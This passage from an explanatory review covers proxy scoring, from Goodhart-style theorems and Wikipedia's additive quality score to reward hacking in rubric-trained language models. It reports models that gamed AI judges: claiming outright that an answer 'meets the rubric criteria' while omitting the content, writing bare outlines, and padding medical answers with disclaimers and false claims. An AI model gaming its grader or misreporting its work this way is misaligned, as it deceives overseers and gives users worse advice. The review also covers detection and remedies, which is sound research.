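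Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, it leaves the unmeasured attributes at their lowest possible level. That level may be tolerable, but their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. The first is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one unmeasured attribute can fall far enough. The first condition typically holds when returns diminish, so that each further gain in revenue is worth less while each further loss of well-being does more harm.

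A report has limited room and a writer has limited time, so citations and quotations do compete with other things. If the council measured only those two, accuracy and clarity could fall a long way. A badly misleading report can be worse than a blank page, because the council might act on it. But the theorem assumes a measure that always rises when a measured attribute improves. The council's maximum marks break that assumption, because a writer with full marks for citations gains nothing by adding another. The theorem also concerns endless optimization, which describes a powerful AI system better than a writer with six hours.

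The same model suggests two remedies. The first is to make the optimizer leave the unmeasured attributes exactly as they were. It can then only help, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for the designers to keep replacing the measured attributes with the ones that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement as long as the optimizer wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. On the website, the designers would have had to start measuring diversity and well-being around the midway point.

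### When a weighted sum can reward honest work

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, show that the problems with a weighted score are often caused by something other than adding the proxies together.

In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. An evaluator can't see the actions, only features such as test scores, and must choose a rule for turning them into a grade. For example, a student might have a test and some homework. An hour of studying raises both marks by 2. An hour of cheating on the test raises the test mark by 3, and an hour of copying homework raises the homework mark by 3. Cheating is therefore the quickest way to raise either mark.

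If the grade depends only on the test, the student gains most by cheating. But if the teacher gives the two marks equal weight, an hour of studying adds (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 2) = 2 to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Studying adds more because it improves both marks. With these figures, this is true whenever the test has between a third and two thirds of the weight.

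To see whether any grading rule could work, Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate how much dishonest effort would replace an hour of studying:

replacement time = (2 ÷ 3) + (2 ÷ 3) = 1.33 hours

Cheating takes longer than the studying it replaces, so some weights make studying the best choice. If an hour of cheating or copying raised a mark by 5, replacing the studying would take 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 hours. The student could then get the same marks in less time and use the time saved to raise them further. No grading rule could prevent this if higher marks never lower the grade and some improvement always raises it.

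Their main theorem generalizes the point. If any rule of that sort can induce a particular division of effort, so can a weighted sum. Where every weighted sum fails, another formula will also fail unless it breaks those conditions, for example by penalizing very high values.

The council's problem differs from the teacher's because a padded sentence can raise citations and quotations together, whereas cheating on the test does not raise the homework mark. Suppose an hour of research adds 2 to each count and an hour of padding adds 3 to each. Forty minutes of padding then adds as much as an hour of research, and no rule of this sort based on those two counts will make research the better choice. The council needs a feature that padding doesn't raise. If an hour of research also adds 1 to substance and padding adds nothing, research is the better choice whenever the weight on substance is greater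 than the other two weights combined.

This result supports addition, but only if the evaluator knows how quickly each action raises each feature. That is hard to know, because a coached student may pad twice as fast as an uncoached one, and weights that keep one of them honest may fail with the other. The result also assumes that people calculate perfectly. The theorem covers which effort a rule can induce, not how fairly it ranks finished texts. A rule that requires a text to meet the criteria together might still rank the council's two reports better than a sum does.

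### Wikipedia's article quality score

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has an additive score of its own. Volunteers grade articles on scales such as the English one, which runs from "stub" to "featured article", but they can't keep up with constant edits in more than 300 languages. Das, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Wikipedia Articles for Content Quality Assessment across Languages*, describe a model that scores any article from six counts:

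score = sum of weight × min(1, value ÷ value needed for full marks)

Because of the "min", a feature adds nothing more to the score once it reaches the required value. Three of the features are adjusted for article length. The model divides the number of references and the number of sections by the square root of the number of characters, so a longer article needs more of both, though not in proportion to its length. The required value for links to other articles is about one per 100 characters.

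Das and colleagues illustrate the features with the English article on Catalan rumba, which then had 3,434 characters. The table applies the published weights and minimum requirements to this article and to a version that an editor has padded without adding a sentence.

| Feature | Weight | Needed for full marks | Article has | Score | Score after padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page length | 0.395 | 10,000 characters | 3,434 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
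| References | 0.181 | 9 at this length | 3 | 0.062 | 0.181 |
| Sections | 0.123 | 6 at this length | 3 | 0.063 | 0.123 |
| Links | 0.115 | 35 at this length | 41 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Pictures and other media | 0.114 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.114 |
| Categories | 0.070 | 5 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.070 |
| Total | 0.998 | | | 0.485 | 0.834 |

Adding six references, three headings, two pictures and four categories raises the score from 0.485 to 0.834, even if the references are irrelevant and the headings only split existing paragraphs. The code for these additions would also lengthen the page, but with about 900 more characters the score would still be 0.83. The model doesn't check facts, so a false claim about where Catalan rumba comes from wouldn't lower the article's score.

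Padding with plain text is much less effective. If the editor tripled the article to 10,000 characters and added nothing else, the score would rise only to 0.556, because the same references, sections and links would be spread over a longer page. Wikimedia's research page on the model, *Research:Prioritization of Wikipedia Articles/Language-Agnostic Quality*, gives this as an advantage of ratios over raw counts, saying that ratios encourage "more controlled growth".

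The calculation probably overstates what padding would gain on the English Wikipedia. The table uses the model's minimum requirements for any language, but the actual requirement is the level that the top 5% of articles in that language reach, if that is higher. If English articles needed 14 categories, a figure that Das and colleagues use as an example, four more would add 0.02 instead of 0.056. The weights may also have changed. Isaac, the Wikimedia developer who built the model, planned to calculate the features from an article's HTML instead of its source code.

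The score works fairly well on articles whose editors had no reason to aim at it. Its rank correlation with editors' grades was 0.79 in English and 0.76 in French, although it matched the exact grade only about 41% and 40% of the time. An older Wikimedia model that uses language-specific features reached a correlation of 0.85 in English. The simpler score is a sensible choice for comparing hundreds of languages, many of which have no such model.

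The weights shouldn't be read as a judgement about what matters in an article. Between the first version and the second, the weight for references fell from 0.486 to 0.181 and the weight for pictures rose from 0.015 to 0.114, but references didn't become less important to readers. The second version has more features and defines some of the old ones differently.

For now, an editor would gain little by padding an article, because people still decide which articles become "featured", and Wikimedia developed the score for research and for finding articles that need work. The most likely harm is that a padded article would drop down the list of those needing work, so its faults would go unfixed for longer. According to the research page, simple scores like this can create "undesirable feedback loops if incorporated into editing workflows", but Das and colleagues write that they don't envision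 any misuse of their work.

That is reasonable as long as nobody benefits from raising the score. But Das and colleagues also suggest using their feature counts to evaluate organized campaigns to improve Wikipedia. If funders judged a campaign by the combined score, its volunteers would have an incentive to add pictures first. On the Catalan rumba article, each of the first two pictures would add 0.057 to the score, nearly three times as much as a reference.

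## What happens when a model is trained to raise a checklist score?

Wikipedia's editors can ignore the quality score, but training changes an AI model specifically to raise its score. Software can often check whether an answer in mathematics or programming is right. It usually can't do this for medical advice or explanations of science, so developers have an AI judge mark each answer against a rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, call this a standard way to train language models on such tasks.

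### Reinforcement learning from a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the method. They took about 20,000 medical questions and as many science questions, and had a stronger model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each one. They then trained a small model by repeating four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question without seeing the rubric.
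2. An AI judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
3. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight. The result, between 0 and 1, is the reward.
4. The training adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become likelier and the others less likely.

Suppose a model is asked how to look after a newly planted street tree, and it writes only four answers. The rubric gives 5 points for saying how much water the tree needs, 3 for explaining why, and 2 for advising the reader to ask a tree specialist.

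| Answer | Amount of water (5) | Reason (3) | Advice to ask a specialist (2) | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| C | Yes | No | No | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| D | No | No | Yes | 0.2 | −0.4 |

Training makes A and B more likely. If the judge wrongly credits C with explaining the reason, C's reward rises to 0.8. That is above the new average of 0.675, so training also makes C more likely, along with whatever wording caused the judge's error. This happens even if the model has no information about the judge or its mistake.

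Developers train models to raise checklist scores because it often works. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, Gunjal and colleagues' best model scored up to 31% higher than one trained on a judge's overall mark without a rubric. The judge used to train that best model read the rubric and gave a single mark, rather than computing a weighted sum of the items. Training on one generic list for every question, with items such as "response is concise", worked less well than using a separate rubric for each.

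### A weak judge and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) tried to measure how much of the gain from training a model to raise a checklist score is real and how much is reward hacking. Reward hacking raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

Researchers at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and, separately, on science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on the training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of the criteria in each subject.

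Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test questions. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
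| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the new credits late in training were false by the panel's standard. The 65% rate for medicine leaves out credits the model already had, so it isn't the share of the total medical score that was false. Some of the rise in the false rate would occur even if the model learned no new way to exploit the judge. Once the model has made the real improvements within its reach, the judge's mistakes will make up more of the remaining new credits. A criterion that the judge credits, rejects and credits again also counts as new each time.

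In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the weak training judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. The same model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316. Training with the weak judge therefore still improved the model, but the later steps undid about a fifth of its HealthBench gain.

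In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Yang and colleagues found a steeper decline in separate experiments, where they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on science rubrics. The score from a stronger judge peaked at 67.5% and then fell by about 22 points, while the training judge's score kept rising. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) used a newer training judge, GPT-5.4-mini, and the training reward still rose while a stronger panel's score fell.

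### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from their four runs. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three main kinds. The first and third criteria in the table come from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, but the answers shown with them are invented. The second example is a real case from Fan and Yoon, in which a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent operation.

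| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that the judge credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | Lists at least three symptoms | Lists two symptoms |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Asks where the patient lives | Notes that guidelines differ between regions |
| Accepting a related point as the exact one | 29.4% | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | States that blood volume rises in pregnancy |

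GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds of false credit occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect fundamental limits of checking answers against rubrics. Two judges are too few to establish that, but the result suggests that a better judge makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

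Fan and Yoon tested whether judges need to see the required content to give credit. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion while leaving general statements in place. Both judges still gave credit in most cases, GPT-4o-mini in 82.0% and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. GPT-5.5 may have missed some of the content it was supposed to delete, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

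### Credit for claims of correctness

If a judge gives credit for content that isn't there, a model can learn to claim it has included the content instead of supplying it. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) reports this in a model trained on science questions. When asked to derive a physics formula, the model wrote that the derivation was complete, that the text was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The answer contained no derivation, but the judge gave it full marks. Another model's answer, which contained actual formulas, got 0.648.

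By step 600, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers as making such claims. The researchers gave the flagged answers back to the same judge, Qwen3-32B, and told it to quote the text that met each criterion and not to reward claims alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

The false credits also gave the model less to learn from. For 41.2% of the questions, all eight answers received full marks on the rubric, so the scores no longer separated better answers from worse ones.

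The model's earlier training may have started the habit. Before the reinforcement learning, it had learned to imitate answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score. A second model instead wrote its own answers and received feedback on them from the larger model, and by step 600 only 1.7% of its answers made such claims. Its average score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889 on regrading, but there were so few answers to regrade that a large change was nearly impossible.

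The problem persisted in a separate run without the instruction to maximize the score. The model began to write outlines of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide an explanation and a numerical example instead of giving them, and the judge awarded this response 30 points out of 30.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a judge a weakness to see how it would affect training. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer praised itself. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after ordinary rubric training. After training with the self-praise bonus, it scored 36.1, which was worse than before training.

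They also added bonuses for particular words, blessings and a fixed format. In two of the eight combinations of bonus and task, the model never learned to exploit the bonus. In the other six, it learned sooner when the rewarded feature had been more common in successful answers early in training. On tasks that test how well a model follows instructions, the model was exploiting the bonus for favoured words by step 116, but it took until step 478 to exploit the one for self-praise, which at first occurred more often in poor answers. Six runs are a small sample, but they suggest that features that usually accompany quality, such as citations and headings, may be among the first that training exploits.

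### Presence-based and absence-based criteria

A perfect judge could not correct a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this second fault in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, where judging errors were relatively rare. With the rubric, the three panel judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the same judges preferred those of the original model on 78.4%. These are their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7:

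| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers' explanation is that most of the criteria were presence-based, meaning that an answer met them by containing something, as with "Lists at least three symptoms". An answer meets an absence-based criterion, such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements", by avoiding something. An AI model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics into these two groups, leaving criteria that carried 1.1% of the weight unclassified.

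| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
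| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something else | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The improvement on presence-based criteria added about 13 points out of 100 to the score. If the trained model had failed every absence-based criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points. Safety disclaimers improved most, as the rule about points per hour of work would predict, because advice to see a doctor takes one sentence. Style also takes little work to improve, but it improved little here. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a shorter training run in which the criteria for style, phrasing and format gained the most.

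Presence-based criteria can still test substance, and half of the weight went to specific facts that a good answer should state. But the rubric deducts little or nothing if an answer states the required fact and adds three false claims. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and answers that met more of the presence-based criteria tended to contain more false claims. These answers also made more claims in total, and the proportion that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria they met, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims.

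The judges' 78.4% preference for the original model is weaker evidence than it appears. Their instructions told them to rate five qualities, including conciseness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. In effect, this was a different rubric, which favoured the original model's style. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating was only slightly lower, at 4.41 compared with 4.64.

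The study also doesn't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics with more absence-based criteria. Their explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the rubric has to change. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) takes that approach.

### The self-internalization gap

Marking every criterion with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning signal in the trained model itself. They put the rubric into the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the model found each token of those answers with the rubric in view and without it. The self-internalization gap is the difference:

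gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

Suppose the typical token has a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it. The gap in log probability is ln 0.45 − ln 0.60 = −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.55, the gap shrinks to −0.09. The model now writes more as it would with the rubric, even in ordinary use, where the rubric is absent.

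The signal works because the answers written with the rubric in view were a good and stable target. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel scored these answers 0.75 before training, so even the original model could meet most of the criteria once it was told what they were. They averaged about 0.81 over the whole run, while the model's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's own score was still at or near its highest at the end, so it did not indicate when the panel's score had peaked. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, across the three model sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage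 points below its best. Stopping at the training judge's peak would have left it between 0.45 and 1.81 points below.

The gap can't reveal criteria missing from the rubric, because its target answers come from that rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept shrinking until the end, even though the judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Small models and AI reference panels

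Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion parameters, and each of their main results comes from a single training run. The other experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of much larger models use similar rewards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) mentions Kimi K2, whose training used explicit evaluation criteria. A larger model might find more of a judge's weaknesses, but its developers can also afford a better judge, so these results don't show how serious the problem is in the leading systems.

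The reference panel is another weak point, because it consists of AI judges that may share the training judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 decisions in each field. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as closely as the panel did, so some of the new credits that the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may have been deserved. The experts also marked answers by older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against either judge.

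*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for a panel by using an artificial task with exact answers. Rules determine whether a request is allowed or blocked, based on ten facts such as the user's role and past violations. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by naming the facts that mattered. Because only 124,416 combinations of facts are possible, a program could work out exactly which reasons were correct.

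One flawed checker tested only whether the facts named in an explanation were enough to settle the decision, so adding irrelevant facts did not lower the score. In two training runs, the average number of facts in an explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. On new cases in the first run, the model scored 0.940 on the checker, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained with the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

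This is clear evidence that training can teach a model to pad, and it doesn't depend on any AI judge's opinion. The size of the effect is less certain. Training with the flawed checker lowered the true score by 0.218 points in the original set-up, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 points in ten repetitions with other software, models and settings. Training with a Claude Haiku model as the judge did no measurable harm, but that was a single run, and the judge only had to identify which facts an explanation named.

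## Can combining the criteria differently prevent the distortion?

An additive score lets a model make up for missing the most important point by covering several easy ones. If that causes most of the harm, combining the same criteria differently should reduce it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, tested this, mainly on medical questions.

### Coverage and appropriateness

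The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to raise its weighted sum on medical rubrics. They then scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each case, the kind the model trained on. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

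Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became almost four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was to avoid a wordy referral that could distract the user from seeking care.

The AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave both scores. It agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as the average physician did (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect). Appropriateness also fell in two other judges' scores. One of those judges, from the same family as the training judge, put the loss at 8 points instead of 28, so the size of the change is less certain than its direction.

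### The edit test before training

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before they trained anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of change at a time and had the training judge rescore them. Naming an item from the checklist without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. If the two effects add up, an answer that loses its key advice and gains one such mention scores about 6 points higher than the original.

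Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by 1.1 points, so the penalty for deleting the key advice was no larger than the judge's ordinary variation.

### ProRubric

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. A group earns points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

group result = result₁ × result₂ × … (each result is 1 or 0)

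score = sum of (group weight × group result) ÷ sum of group weights

A group's weight is the total weight of its criteria. One training question came from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorted the question's 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests to expect (36) and clear explanation (20).

Each group also has a failure clause, and an answer that triggers it fails the whole group, however good the rest is. For example, an answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent. A language model writes the groups and clauses once, before training, and the training judge gives one verdict per group.

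Grouping changes what a single criterion is worth. In a weighted sum, a criterion with 10% of the weight always adds 10 points. Suppose it shares a group worth 40 points with three others, and the answer's chances of meeting them are independent:

expected gain = 40 × chance of meeting the other three

If the model meets each of the others half the time, the gain is 40 × 0.125 = 5 points. If it meets each 90% of the time, the gain is 29 points. Adding a fact therefore raises the score more when the model is already likely to meet the rest of the group.

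Of the council's two street-tree reports, the padded one scored 82 and the other 63. The same method can reverse that ranking if the council groups citations with substance and quotations with structure, and counts half marks as meeting a criterion.

| Group | Weight | Sincere report | Padded report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and substance | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Quotations and structure | 40 | 0 | 40 |
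| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The padded report got only 12 of 30 for substance, so its citations now earn nothing. But the result depends on how the council sets up the groups. If it required 60% instead of half marks, the sincere report would fail on citations as well as quotations and lose by 40 to 0. If it put the three counts in one group and substance in another, the padded report would win by 70 to 30, because grouping helps only when the easy criteria share a group with a hard one.

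The edit test shows a similar mixture of success and failure:

| Change to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in strict groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Strict grouping stops the reward for dropping names, and the failure clauses penalize a needless test. But deleting the key advice lowers the score by only 2.2 points, even though this is the fault that ProRubric is supposed to prevent. A likely reason is that many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the relevant group, so the deletion couldn't lower their score for that group any further.

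### Results and controls

The model trained with ProRubric scored 35.0 for coverage and 36.8 for appropriateness. Both scores were higher than those of the model trained on the weighted sum, but appropriateness was still 17 points below that of the untrained model. The scores for each trained model in the table are averages of three runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per answer |
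|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in strict groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |
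| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 | 10,600 |

Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving formatting no weight didn't help either. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem doesn't rule out that other weights would have worked, but a designer would have to find them. When a different judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the finished models, the ProRubric model still scored higher for appropriateness than the weighted-sum model, at 20.3 against 14.4.

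The researchers also tried a training penalty that grows as the model's output moves away from the untrained model's. A strong penalty restored the weighted-sum model's appropriateness to 49.3 but left its coverage at 28.4, so the model had learned little. With a weaker penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum. ProRubric with the weaker penalty may be the most useful combination in the study, since it keeps almost half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and loses only 6 points of appropriateness.

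The strictness of the groups made little difference. Partial credit worked about as well, and so did one overall mark from a judge that read the whole checklist, the method behind Gunjal and colleagues' best model. The paper accepts these results and concludes that the harm comes from scoring each small criterion separately and adding up the results. That is plausible, but an overall mark changes more than how the scores are combined, because it also lets the judge consider qualities that the checklist omits, such as clarity.

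A model trained to copy prepared answers, each the best of six by rubric score, did better still on the medical measures. It scored 66.3 for appropriateness and roughly matched ProRubric on coverage. Using a rubric to choose good examples may do less harm than training a model to raise its own score. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained by imitation lost 12 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while ProRubric gained 7.

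### Writing and other fields

The weighted sum did not cause this harm in writing tasks. The researchers compared fields by scoring answers on four general criteria, including whether an answer dealt with the main request first and left out unhelpful material. The table shows the change in scores from the untrained model.

| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
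| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Two AI judges that compared pairs of answers without a rubric also preferred the trained writing model almost every time. This is partly because naming an item earned no detectable points under the writing rubrics. But adding unrequested material earned 18.9 points there, almost as much as in medicine, so the paper's theory predicts at least some harm. The paper does not explain why the judges still preferred the trained model. Extra detail may improve a story more than it improves medical advice.

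In science, the judges disagreed about whether training had done harm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the trained model's answer higher in 262 of 300 pairs and the untrained model's higher in 3, while GPT-5.6-luna rated the untrained model's higher in 151 and the trained model's higher in 15. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges seem to have weighed these qualities differently.

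### The cost of strict grouping

If a group of criteria earns points only when all of them are met, one wrong verdict can lose the whole group's points. Suppose a judge checks eight criteria separately, gets each right 95% of the time and makes its errors independently. A perfect answer then earns the group's points only 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the time. Under a weighted sum, it would lose an average of 5% of those points. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) defends weighted sums on the grounds that independent errors tend to average out over many criteria.

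ProRubric's judge gives one verdict per group, which avoids multiplying eight separate errors. But it must detect when a single requirement in the group is missing, and the judges that Mahmoud and colleagues studied often counted partly met requirements as fully met.

A correct verdict can also be too harsh. In the car accident example, the emergency group fails if the answer doesn't tell the user to avoid eating and drinking. An answer that tells the user to go straight to hospital but omits this warning would lose all 59 points, the same as one that tells them to stay at home.

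*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an even stricter rule, under which the reward for content drops to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Wrongly judging that an answer fails one essential criterion would therefore remove its whole reward for content.

Strict rules also produce ties, which leave the model no differences in reward to learn from. When ProRubric merged all the criteria into a single group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets, because an answer that met every requirement but one scored the same as an answer that met none.

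*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a compromise, using a graph of which criteria depend on others. An answer that failed to identify the illness might then get less credit for explaining a treatment, but it would keep its credit for unrelated points. The method needs a reliable graph for every question.

### Addition or omission?

Mahmoud and colleagues blame the contents of the rubrics, which mostly reward adding things and rarely penalize errors or clutter. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, however, reports that the same medical criteria, word for word, did less harm when grouped. This is good evidence that summing the criteria scores is part of the problem. But grouping recovered only 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, so most of the loss needs another explanation.

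The paper's data also support the other view. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric. It required the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised the weighted-sum model's appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as grouping did, and raised ProRubric's from 36.8 to 43.1. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. Still, the result shows that a weighted sum does less damage when the rubric includes what had been missing.

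ProRubric also fills some omissions, because its failure clauses forbid things that the original criteria never mentioned. The two diagnoses are therefore compatible. Padding raises scores when easy points add up and nothing in the rubric takes points away. Grouping reduces the accumulation of easy points but doesn't eliminate it, since the groups' scores are still added together, and ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

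### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues keep the weighted sum but vary which criteria count. At each training step, Rubric Dropout ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria for a question and scores all the answers to that question on the rest. A stock heading that satisfies "well-organized" adds nothing to the score when that criterion is dropped. On average, each criterion keeps its usual share of the weight, so padding still raises scores, but less reliably.

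Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge fell about 22 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. Dropout raised the average score over the last third of training from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. But dropping 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Dropout also did not help with criteria about citations. The stronger judge accepted at most 0.5% of them with or without it.

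Random dropping works less well when criteria overlap. One rubric for a simple question about rolling a die requires both a logical step-by-step order and at least four numbered sections with headings. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time, so a templated answer usually still gets some credit. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together.

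Most of these results come from single training runs and may be unreliable, because scores varied between runs in the one setting that was repeated. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions with half the criteria dropped scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The paper's largest medical gain came from the first of these runs and did not recur in the second.

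### Balancing the dimensions of a rubric

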